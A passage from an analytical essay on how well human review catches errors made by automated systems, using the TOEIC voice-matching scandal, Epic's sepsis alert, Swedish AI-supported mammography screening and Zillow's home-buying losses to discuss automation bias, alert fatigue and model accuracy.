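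A proper appeal looks like the more feasible remedy for Meta's wrongful bans. There are far fewer disputed bans than posts, and a reviewer can ask the account's owner for an explanation or check whether the account was hacked. A platform could also hide an account during the appeal and delete nothing until a person has decided.

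## The English-test cheating detector: human reviewers who confirmed errors

When Srivastava and Sah calculated what a lender would save by hiring reviewers, they assumed, without measuring it, that the reviewers would catch 85% of the model's failures. In a much larger human review in 2014, an American testing organisation used software to look for cheats in an English test and had two people check every match. The British government cancelled visas based on the results. Nobody measured how many mistakes these reviewers caught either, and people still disagree about how many of the accused were innocent.

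Many foreign students in Britain had to pass an approved English test, such as the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC), run by Educational Testing Service (ETS). In February 2014 the BBC broadcast footage of organised fraud at two test centres, where stand-ins took the speaking test for candidates and invigilators read out the answers to multiple-choice questions. At the request of the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, ETS used voice recognition software to search its recordings of speaking tests for the same voice under more than one name, which suggested a professional stand-in.

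### Two listeners for every match

The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019), by the UK's public spending watchdog, gives the numbers at each stage:

| Stage | Tests |
|---|---|
| ETS checked, in the UK and overseas | 66,471 |
| Software flagged | 58,464 (88%) |
| Both listeners confirmed | 33,735 (58% of those flagged) |
| Listeners had at least some doubt | 24,729 (42% of those flagged) |

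ETS then reclassified some tests to fit the pattern of results at their test centre. In the end it declared 33,663 UK tests "invalid", meaning it saw clear evidence of cheating, and 22,476 "questionable". It cleared 2,222. The often-quoted 97% is the share of UK tests that ended up invalid or questionable, not the share that the software flagged.

The listeners did reject matches, but this seldom cleared anyone, because ETS classed most of the rejected matches as "questionable". ETS could put a test in this category just because many others at the same centre were invalid. Its lists also suggest that it declared 462 more tests invalid than the listeners had confirmed, so some candidates may have lost the protection of the two-person rule.

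Checking 58,464 matches twice takes about 117,000 judgements. ETS began with 19 staff with experience of voice checks on another of its tests, and later added about 70 more. Split equally, the work would come to roughly 1,300 judgements each. The new staff attended a training event and worked with an experienced "buddy". ETS released a few who did not meet its standard.

### How many of the accused were innocent

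ETS had never used voice recognition on this test before, and it had no pilot or control group. Five civil servants visited ETS in June 2014 and listened to a few recordings, but none had expertise in the technology. The Home Office revoked visas for two years before it asked an expert how reliable the results were.

Cheating was certainly widespread. About 92% of the invalid tests had scores typical of a fluent speaker, while the scores of cleared candidates followed a normal distribution. By 2019, courts had convicted 25 people of organising fraud. The dispute is about how many honest candidates ETS accused.

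In 2015 an expert for the National Union of Students, Philip Harrison, suggested that the process could have wrongly accused up to 2,000 people. He assumed that the software got 1–20% of recordings wrong and that human checkers were wrong up to 30% of the time. Multiplying the two upper figures gives 6%, or about 2,000 of the invalid tests. In 2016 the Home Office's expert, Peter French, who worked for the same company as Harrison, put the errors at well below 1%, or fewer than about 350 people. He started from a 2% error rate in a pilot on a different ETS test and argued that strict human checks would have reduced that rate further.

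Neither expert knew what software ETS had used or how well the listeners performed, and neither heard many recordings. French had more information, but his reasoning depends on how one interprets the listeners' rejections. If only 2% of the flagged matches were wrong, about 1,200 tests would have been affected, yet the listeners rejected 24,729. They may have followed a strict rule and rejected many correct matches, or the software may have done far worse on this test than in the pilot.

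Suppose every rejected match was wrong and the listeners caught 90% of the wrong ones. The software would then have made about 27,500 false matches, and the listeners would have confirmed 2,750 of them, about 8% of all the matches they confirmed. This is an unlikely extreme, since the listeners were supposed to reject a match if they had any doubt. But it shows that a high rejection rate is not evidence of a low final error rate, even when reviewers catch 90% of the false matches.

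A second listener may also catch fewer errors than expected. If each listener would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only 9%. If the same muffled recordings fooled both, the figure would stay at 30%. Harrison thought half of the few recordings he heard were not good enough for voice recognition.

People are also surprisingly bad at comparing voices. Biometric Update's *Voice biometrics software outperforms humans in courtroom setting* describes an experiment in which a forensic voice comparison system did better than every human listener. ETS's listeners were trained and ETS used different software, so the result doesn't directly apply to them, but it is a reason not to assume that a person checking a voice match is more reliable than the software.

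The courts' view has moved in the Home Office's favour. The High Court's *Hossain & Ors v The Home Office* (2026) summarises the rulings. In 2016 an immigration tribunal found "multiple frailties" in the evidence and only narrowly gave the accused a case to answer. In 2022 the same tribunal, after hearing more evidence, called the voice recognition process "clearly and overwhelmingly reliable" and saw no proper basis for a false positive rate above 3%. If that limit applies to the invalid tests, up to about 1,000 of them could be mistakes. In 2019 a cross-party group of MPs and peers had called the evidence "confused, misleading, incomplete and unsafe", according to EIN's *New decision departs from SM and Qadir*.

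The tribunal's 3% is a judgement based on the evidence the two sides presented, not a measurement. It is probably a better guide than Harrison's upper limit, but the true error rate remains unknown.

### The right voice under the wrong name

The listeners compared voices but could not tell whether a recording belonged to the candidate whose name was on it. Some of the recordings came from test centres that were criminal enterprises.

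Three computing experts, including one for the Home Office, examined this problem in 2016 and largely agreed. One of them, Peter Sommer, explains their concerns in evidence to Parliament, which is included in *TOEIC Common Documents*, a collection by Bindmans, the law firm that represented many of the students. A session could include both honest candidates and people who had paid for a result, and staff who wanted enough passes might not have cared which recording went with which name. The files the experts saw also lacked the candidates' identity numbers, which would have allowed a cross-check.

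Naveed Khan, from Pakistan, took the test at Darwin College in November 2011. ETS declared his result invalid, along with 79% of the tests taken there that day. He agreed that the voice on the recording was not his, but in 2019 a judge heard his evidence and found that he had taken his own test. The judge noted that some centres had used a "hidden room", where stand-ins took the test at the same time as the candidates and the centre submitted only the stand-ins' answers.

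The tribunal was sceptical of such explanations in 2022. Sommer had conceded that accidental mix-ups were very unlikely and that he could not point to any actual error. A fraudulent centre also had good reason to credit a stand-in's work to the customer who had paid for it. These are strong arguments that mix-ups were rare. But where one did happen, a correct voice match, correctly confirmed by two listeners, would still have incriminated the wrong person. Similarly, Meta's classifier may have been right about the posts that hackers had put on Athenia Rodney's account.

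### Visas, appeals and damages

The Home Office cancelled or refused permission to stay in more than 40,000 cases, according to the High Court. It had to match ETS's lists to its own records, and by 2016 it had confirmed only 16,000 of about 42,000 matches. The National Audit Office found that at least 11,000 people who had taken the test had left the country by March 2019, including about 2,500 whom the government removed by force. Some may have left for unrelated reasons.

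An appeal could correct a mistake, but slowly. Many people could appeal only from abroad until the courts ruled in December 2017 that this was inadequate. Khan lost his permission to stay in December 2014 and won his appeal in July 2019. By then people with invalid or questionable results had won about 3,700 first appeals, roughly 40% of those decided. Many won on other grounds, such as family life, so this figure, like the one for YouTube's appeals, is not an error rate. The Home Office analysed only the first 385 cases it lost. Tribunals had found the person innocent in 17% of them and had found cheating unproven in 57%.

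Redress is still incomplete. The PIE News' *TOEIC scandal* (2024) reports that in February 2024 the Home Office said it was "too soon" for a streamlined compensation scheme. By June 2026, 13 of the 23 damages claims brought by Bindmans had settled. That month the High Court barred the Home Office from repeating its fraud allegations against Khan and another claimant, because it had not appealed when they won. It can still make the allegation against a third, Mosaraf Hossain, whose appeal never reached a decision. Solicitors Journal's *High Court strips fraud insinuations from Home Office defences* reports that a later ruling also removed passages insinuating fraud from the Home Office's defences. These rulings concern the finality of earlier decisions and do not settle how accurate the software was.

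### Why reviewers defer to a machine

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. It can lead them to act on wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls these commission and omission errors, respectively. ETS's listeners risked commission errors because the software had already flagged every match they heard.

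Human reviewers can confirm a machine's errors for several reasons. The first answer they see can influence them even when they are trying to judge independently, an effect called anchoring. People become less vigilant when a machine is usually right, as Uber's operator in Tempe may have. Time pressure encourages reviewers to agree because agreeing is usually quicker than investigating. Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of warnings without reading them.

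A reviewer may also have something to lose by disagreeing. NarxCare, software used in the United States, uses prescription records to give doctors a score for a patient's risk of overdosing on opioids and similar drugs. A doctor who prescribes despite a high score may have to justify the decision if the patient is harmed, but is less likely to face questions for wrongly refusing pain relief. Doctors are formally free to ignore the score, but they have an incentive to follow it that more training in spotting errors would not change.

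### Experiments with wrong advice

Experimenters who plant errors know how many there are, so they can measure the share that reviewers catch. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results. The last column applies each catch rate to Srivastava and Sah's credit example, where the loss per decision was $1,275 with hardly any oversight and $225 with reviewers who caught 85% of failures.

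| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong | Lender's loss per decision at that catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | $1,203 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | $1,128 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | $818 |

The lender's reviewers cost $100 per decision. If they performed like the inexperienced radiologists, they would save only $72, so the lender would be better off without them. Reviewers who performed like the most experienced group would still be worth hiring. The experiment used mammograms rather than loan files, and its simulated system was wrong unusually often, but 85% still looks optimistic for reviewers who see the machine's answer first.

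Other studies have found similar effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than without it. The review also reports that junior staff accept wrong advice more often, that people defer more when an answer is hard to verify, and that AI explanations do not reliably help.

Reviewers can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, in which those who could use a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those who could not scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of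 the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI. These results involve older models, and stronger models are harder for a reviewer to outperform.

Recent trials with language models have had mixed results. According to the review for psychologists, one randomised trial found significant automation bias among doctors who used a state-of-the-art model. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary clinics, a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who had not, which suggests that the first group was not copying it. These doctors saw their patients in person and could ask their own questions. However, the comparison doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors they would have caught.

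### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses both explanations of AI incidents. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. But a radiologist who knows about this bias may still be unable to see that a particular suggestion is wrong.

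For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 also generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. It allows exceptions, including for uses in migration where the law considers the rule disproportionate. It is debatable whether ETS's software would fall into this category, and the Act does not apply in Britain. But ETS already had two people check each match, so requiring two reviewers would have changed little.

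Article 15 covers the system's output, which must have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. It sets no general minimum, but the provider must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions. This article might have been more useful for ETS, because a company can't declare an accuracy figure without testing the system.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment postponing the requirements took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as biometrics, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

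### What would have made the check work

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of incidents, lists the English-test case under "lack of capability or robustness", a machine-assigned label. The label fits the case of a student whose own voice the software mistook for a stand-in's. A correct match, or a listener who noticed the mistake, would have saved that student's visa. But if a student's name was on someone else's recording, better voice recognition would have made no difference, and only a check on who had made the recording could have helped.

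ETS could have tested its listeners by mixing in pairs of recordings that it knew came from different people. It probably had suitable recordings, because it ran at least one test centre itself and nobody has found evidence of fraud there. The share of these pairs that both listeners wrongly confirmed as matches would have given the Home Office an error rate before it cancelled any visas.

The Home Office could also have let the accused hear the recordings first. Anyone who recognised their own voice could have given a fresh sample for comparison, which would have exposed a false match. Instead, people learned only later that they could get the recordings from ETS.

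Sommer recommended a new, properly supervised test as the "sensible and low cost" response. The Home Office offered a resit to people with questionable results but not to those it accused outright. It invited 1,400 people, and 350 accepted. A new test would have shown whether the accused could speak English, which was the reason for requiring the test, though it would not have proved that they had been honest in 2011, because fluent speakers sometimes cheat too. The accused could have kept their visas for the few weeks it took.

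## The Epic sepsis alert: an inaccurate model with doctors in charge

ETS's listeners heard only the recordings that the software had flagged. This was enough to protect honest students, who were not harmed when the software missed a cheat. In a hospital, the patients whom the software fails to flag may be the ones in most danger. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals use, cannot prescribe a drug or order a test. It alerts doctors and nurses, who decide what to do. In the best-known test of its first version, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although this arrangement should be fairly safe if incidents stem from deployment design.

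### How the alert reaches staff

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research that associates each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% rise in mortality, but sepsis is hard to recognise in its early stages.

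Epic Systems sells electronic health record software, which more than half of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021. Epic built its first sepsis model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems and released it in 2018. The model was a form of regression, which adds up weighted facts from a patient's record, such as age, laboratory results and medication. It gave each patient a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes.

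*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes how the alert worked in two Houston emergency departments. Once a patient's score reached 6, the threshold Epic recommended, an interrupting pop-up appeared, but only when a doctor or nurse opened that patient's chart. The pop-up was a soft warning, meaning staff could still decide that the patient didn't have sepsis.

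### The Michigan test

Epic's information sheet listed an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and tossing a coin gives 0.5.

Karandeep Singh, a doctor at the University of Michigan, chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning in the university's hospitals. The hospitals had licensed Epic's model, but nobody independent had tested it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. In 2021 Singh and his colleagues published a study that compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. The model had an AUC of 0.63.

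Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%. At the threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). But it produced alerts for 6,971 stays, or 18%, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff who examined each patient only at the first alert would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Staff who responded to every alert, looking for patients who would develop sepsis within four hours, would have needed 109 examinations per case.

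The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came largely from definitions. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards gives the doctor no new information, even though it looks like a success in the data.

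Researchers later tested how much the model depended on such clues. When they used only data from before patients had received treatment or medical tests, it did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024). Dutta and colleagues report an AUC of 0.47 on this data, compared with 0.62 on the full data.

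Epic disputed the 2021 study, saying that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which produces more false alarms, and that its system had "helped clinicians save thousands of lives". CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* quotes figures from Epic in which 16% of alerts were correct at a threshold of 4% and 50% at a threshold of 40%. But raising the threshold also means missing more patients with sepsis, and at Michigan the model already missed two-thirds of them at a threshold of 6.

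Some evidence supports the second reply. In a before-and-after study, Cull and colleagues found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after one health system introduced an alert based on the model. Dutta and colleagues consider this study highly prone to bias. It identified patients by billing codes, and staff who pay more attention to sepsis probably diagnose more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment hasn't improved.

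### Patients who trigger no alert

A doctor can correct a false alarm by examining the patient, but no alert appears when the model misses a case. Training staff better or having two people review every alert, as ETS did with its voice matches, would therefore not help a patient whose score stayed at 3.

Srivastava and Sah's formula fits missed sepsis cases poorly. In the formula, human oversight lowers the propagation probability by blocking failed outputs, but when the model misses a case, there is no alert to block. The harm comes from treatment that nobody starts, so having a doctor review alerts before acting on them does not reduce it.

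Staff did not depend entirely on the alert. About 60% of the patients whom the model missed at Michigan still received antibiotics on time, meaning before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. The other 40%, roughly 680 people, did not. The model flagged another 183 patients who didn't get antibiotics on time, so it flagged only about a fifth of the roughly 860 patients for whom a warning would have been most useful.

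A missed patient is no worse off than in a hospital without the software, unless staff take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is well. That would be a form of automation bias, and the Michigan figures can't show how often it happened. Such studies may also leave out some missed cases. Wong and colleagues' 2026 validation counted patients as having sepsis only if someone had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so a patient whom both the doctors and the model overlooked would count as not having sepsis.

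### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is people's tendency to stop responding to alarms after too many false or unhelpful ones. The Michigan figures suggest how quickly it could set in:

| Patients flagged at Michigan | Number | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Did not have sepsis | 6,128 | 88% |
| Had sepsis and got antibiotics on time | 660 | 9% |
| Had sepsis and did not get antibiotics on time | 183 | 3% |

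A nurse who works three shifts a week and sees one newly flagged patient per shift would see a patient with sepsis about every eight shifts, but one whose treatment was going to be late only about every 38 shifts, or once in three months. These figures somewhat understate the alert's value, because some of the 660 patients treated promptly may have been treated promptly because of it. Still, a nurse could reasonably conclude from experience that the alert was rarely worth an interruption.

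Suppose staff then respond to half of the alerts, and can't tell from the pop-up which ones are true. The share of sepsis patients whom they find through the alert is the share the model flags multiplied by the share of alerts they answer:

0.33 × 0.5 = 0.165

Staff would find about 17% of the patients with sepsis this way. Even perfectly diligent staff would find only 33%. A more accurate model would flag more of these patients, and staff would probably respond to more of its alerts, since people have more reason to answer an alarm that is usually right.

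*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department where an earlier alert, based on simple rules, had produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged from it. For its replacement, the researchers chose a threshold that would limit false alarms, and accepted that the new alert would catch 76% of cases instead of the 80% they had aimed for.

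The University of Michigan paused its Epic alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. Three weeks after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, the proportion of patients triggering an alert each day had risen from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

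These extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. The researchers did not measure accuracy. Even a correct alert can be a burden when nobody has time to respond to it, or when the hospital's sepsis procedures are designed for bacterial infections and the patient has a virus. Pausing the alerts was a deployment decision, and perhaps a sensible one, but it also stopped any correct warnings the model was giving.

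### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study came out, and released it in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company also replaced its definition of sepsis with an international consensus one, Sepsis-3. The new model combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' records.

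The second version of Epic's model is clearly better than the first. Wong and colleagues ran both on the same patients in four US health systems, and the second did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before a clinician had shown signs of suspecting sepsis.

| Test | Version | Stays with sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
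|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | First | 7% | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | Second, locally trained | 2–6% | 60% (set by the researchers) | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | Second, locally trained | 3% | 82% | 11% |
| Tufts Medicine, 2024 | Second, standard | 3% | 62% | 15% |

Staff at Mass General Brigham, the Boston hospital group that Dutta and colleagues studied, would still have to examine about nine patients to find one with sepsis, which is no improvement on the Michigan test (last column). But sepsis was less than half as common in the Boston data, and a rarer condition produces more false alarms for each true one. The researchers also chose a threshold that caught far more of the cases. Even if staff left half the alerts unanswered, they would find 41% of sepsis cases through the model, more than Michigan staff could have found with the first version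 by answering every alert. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so this comparison is rough.

The new version's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless the hospital has a blood count for the patient. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the definition before they had a blood count, and Wong and colleagues had to exclude them. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues tested whether the new version saves lives.

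By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of the sepsis model, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Patients at those organisations can benefit from the more accurate second version only if their organisation decides to deploy it.

### Muting the alerts

Hospitals often try to reduce alert fatigue by muting a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues recommend this kind of strategy. In their data, muting alerts for eight hours substantially reduced their number but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

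*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious drawback at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston. The researchers first evaluated the model in the usual way, taking one score from each hospital stay. For patients who developed sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which gave an AUC of 0.86. But choosing that score requires knowing when sepsis will begin, and it ignores any false alarms earlier in the stay. When they judged the model's predictions hour by hour, as a nurse would experience them, the AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

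They then simulated muting each patient's alerts for eight hours, a measure meant to protect the staff's attention. The AUC fell again, to 0.53, which is hardly better than chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early on, and the muting then suppresses the correct alert.

The Tufts hospitals tested the standard version, without local training. Locally trained versions did much better on similar measures, with an AUC of 0.84 over eight hours at Mass General Brigham, and muting might do less damage with those versions. A hospital would have to test the model together with its muting rule to find out.

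### Would a better check have been enough?

For a patient who triggered no alert and got antibiotics late, a correct alert would probably have prevented the delay, as long as someone acted on it. Reviewing alerts more carefully would not have helped, because there was no alert to review. Nurses could have screened every patient for sepsis at regular intervals. That might have worked, but it would have been more a second method of detection than a check on the first, and it would have taken much of the time that an automatic alert is supposed to save.

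The answers are different when staff dismissed a correct alert, because only a better response could have helped that patient. Yet the model's inaccuracy weakened the staff's check on it, since false alarms were part of the reason they dismissed alerts. False alarms had a similar effect at Uber, where they led engineers to restrict the brakes.

Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) draw a different conclusion from the Epic model in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*. They argue that organisations put too much faith in predictive accuracy, which often fails to improve outcomes, and they contrast Epic's reported AUC of over 0.80 with the missed patients and alert fatigue that followed. This is an odd example to use, since the Michigan study found that the predictions were poor. Their better argument is that the people at highest risk are not always the ones who would benefit most from attention.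 For example, a patient already on antibiotics may have a high risk of sepsis but gain nothing from an alert.

### Mammograms in Sweden

Breast screening in Sweden had a more accurate model and a workflow that dealt better with the model's misses. Normally, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or an AI-supported one, as reported in HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

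The software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists also used the software as decision support while reading. The full results came out in January 2026:

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
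| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found more cancers without raising more false alarms, and their reading workload fell by 44%. About 82 women in one group and 93 in the other had cancers found between screenings, a 12% difference that was not statistically significant. The trial met its main aim, which was to show that the new procedure was not worse on this measure.

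The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% may also partly reflect the detection of more slow-growing cancers, which raises the percentage even if some of them would never have harmed anyone. However, most of the additional cancers were small, invasive tumors that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets as a sign of real benefit. Women in the AI group were also less likely to be diagnosed with aggressive or advanced cancer in the following two years, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

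The sorting rule makes women with tumours more likely than others to get a second reader only if the scores are related to cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in Sweden with a newer one on past examinations. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under the Swedish rule, the update would cut the share of these cancers that only one radiologist reads from about 13% to 6.5%. It would make no difference to cancers that surfaced between screenings, because both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of them.

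In Sweden, one radiologist still looked at the images when the score was low, but a low sepsis score did not prompt anyone to look at the patient. Sweden could do this because it was already paying for two readers. No hospital could have a doctor re-examine every patient every 15 minutes, which is how often the sepsis model produces a score.

The radiologists could see the software's output, so the trial's results already include any automation bias. The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the model's accuracy and how much from the sorting rule, because it tested them together. Researchers could separate the two effects by running the same rule with a worse model, but it would be hard to justify doing that to patients.

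## Zillow's house purchases, 2021: why accuracy matters even with checks

The Swedish hospitals kept a radiologist looking at every mammogram, whereas the American property website Zillow gave its staff less and less say over the prices its software offered for houses. In 2021 Zillow bought thousands of houses for more than it could sell them for. Keeping the staff's checks could have prevented only some of these mistakes, because the staff didn't know where house prices were heading either.

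### From estimates to offers

Zillow has published computer estimates of house values, called Zestimates, since 2006. In April 2018 it started buying houses itself through a new business, Zillow Offers, which made owners cash offers, renovated the houses and resold them. The business wanted volume more than a large profit on each house, according to Zillow Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed in an investor lawsuit. Thin margins left little room for error. Zillow Group (2021) said on a call with analysts that it had to forecast prices three to six months ahead and aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even.

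Bloomberg Businessweek reports that Zillow originally hired local estate agents to value each house, compared their figure with the software's, and had a team in Seattle vet the offers. Under Rich Barton, the chief executive, Zillow minimised the roles of both the agents and the team to get offers out faster. In February 2021 it began using the Zestimate as its initial offer in some markets. This removed the pricing expert from the process, according to the investors' complaint, which the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2022) summarises.

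House prices then rose faster than Zillow's models had predicted, so its offers were too low and it bought fewer houses than it wanted. The company had also just made a record quarterly profit of $52 million, which, according to Fortune (2022), encouraged it to buy much faster. In the second quarter Zillow raised its offers. The court rulings in Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026) recount the investors' allegation that managers added as much as 7% to the software's prices under Project Ketchup, a programme meant to help Zillow catch up with its rivals. The allegation is unproven, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial for September 2027. But Zillow acknowledges in its own petition that it made adjustments to avoid offering too little, and that these overshot when price growth slowed that summer.

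House prices were still rising, but more slowly. Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold 3,032, Michigan Public reports. On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it was closing the business and cutting about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million and expected to lose another $240–265 million in the fourth quarter. The write-down and expected losses came to as much as $569 million, or about $30,000 a house. Zillow had made 5.76% per house in the second quarter and expected to lose 5–7% in the fourth.

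### The other reasons Zillow gave

Barton mainly blamed forecasting. Zillow had also overestimated how quickly it could expand, and it couldn't find enough workers to renovate the houses. Bloomberg Businessweek found that the median time between buying and reselling a house rose from about 50 days for houses sold in March to 84 for those sold in October. Each extra week cost Zillow interest and taxes, and left more time for prices to diverge from the forecast.

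He also said the business served too few people, since only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow. That figure is hard to reconcile with a southern California employee's claim, reported by Inman (2021), that Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, more than the 50–60% executives wanted. The two figures may cover different sellers and different periods.

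The most revealing reason Barton gave for closing Zillow Offers was the need for capital. He told analysts that Zillow could have solved its forecasting problems in most markets, but that the business had to become at least ten times larger to work, which would put too much of the company's money at risk. This weakens the claim that bad forecasts alone ended the business. However, the capital a company needs to cover possible losses depends on how wrong its forecasts might be, so the two reasons overlap a good deal.

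Based on interviews with employees, competitors and others, Bloomberg Businessweek attributes the failure to how Zillow used its tools rather than to bad data or faulty code. Zillow did choose to bid more aggressively, after its competitor Redfin had begun making more cautious offers in March. But the models had first underestimated price growth, and the managers who corrected for this then overestimated it.

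Correct forecasts would have prevented most of the loss, though probably no one could have made them. An expert who visited a house could have lowered an offer for a leaking roof, but couldn't have foreseen a slowdown in the housing market. A limit on how many houses Zillow could own would have been a more useful check. In the third quarter it bought about three houses for each one it sold, so it was committing money much faster than it was finding out whether its prices were right. If it had bought half as many at the same prices, it would have lost roughly half as much.

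### Why unbiased estimates still lose money

Even if Zillow had forecast the market perfectly, owners would still have known things about their houses that its model didn't account for. Mind Matters (2021) mentions quirky layouts and neighbours with pit bulls and cars on blocks. When one side of a deal knows more than the other, the deals that go through tend to be bad for the side that knows less, which economists call adverse selection.

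Suppose a company makes offers on 100 houses, each worth $400,000. Its estimates are $20,000 too high for half the houses and $20,000 too low for the rest, so the average error is zero. The owners know what their houses are worth. The 50 who are offered $380,000 refuse, and the 50 who are offered $420,000 accept:

50 × $20,000 = $1,000,000 lost

The company overpays for every house it buys, even though the errors across all 100 estimates average zero. If it halves its error to $10,000, it still buys 50 houses but loses only $500,000. If the errors instead vary in size and follow a bell curve centred on zero, the average overpayment on accepted offers is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so halving the standard deviation still halves the average loss per house.

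The owner effectively checks each offer, but rejects mistakes that favour the company and accepts those that hurt it. The company could protect itself by lowering every offer by $20,000. It would then pay exactly $400,000 for each house it bought and break even before costs, but if it lowered offers further, it would lose all the well-informed owners. Many real owners will take somewhat less for the kind of quick and certain sale that Zillow provided.

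Homeowners knew much more about their houses than Zillow did. According to Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021, the Zestimate's median error was 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes. On a $400,000 house, an error of 7.26% is about $29,000. The estimate is presumably better for listed homes partly because the asking price reflects some of what the owner knows. Zillow could use more than the Zestimate to set its final offers, but having an expert inspect the house is one of the few ways to narrow the information gap, and Zillow had cut back on experts.

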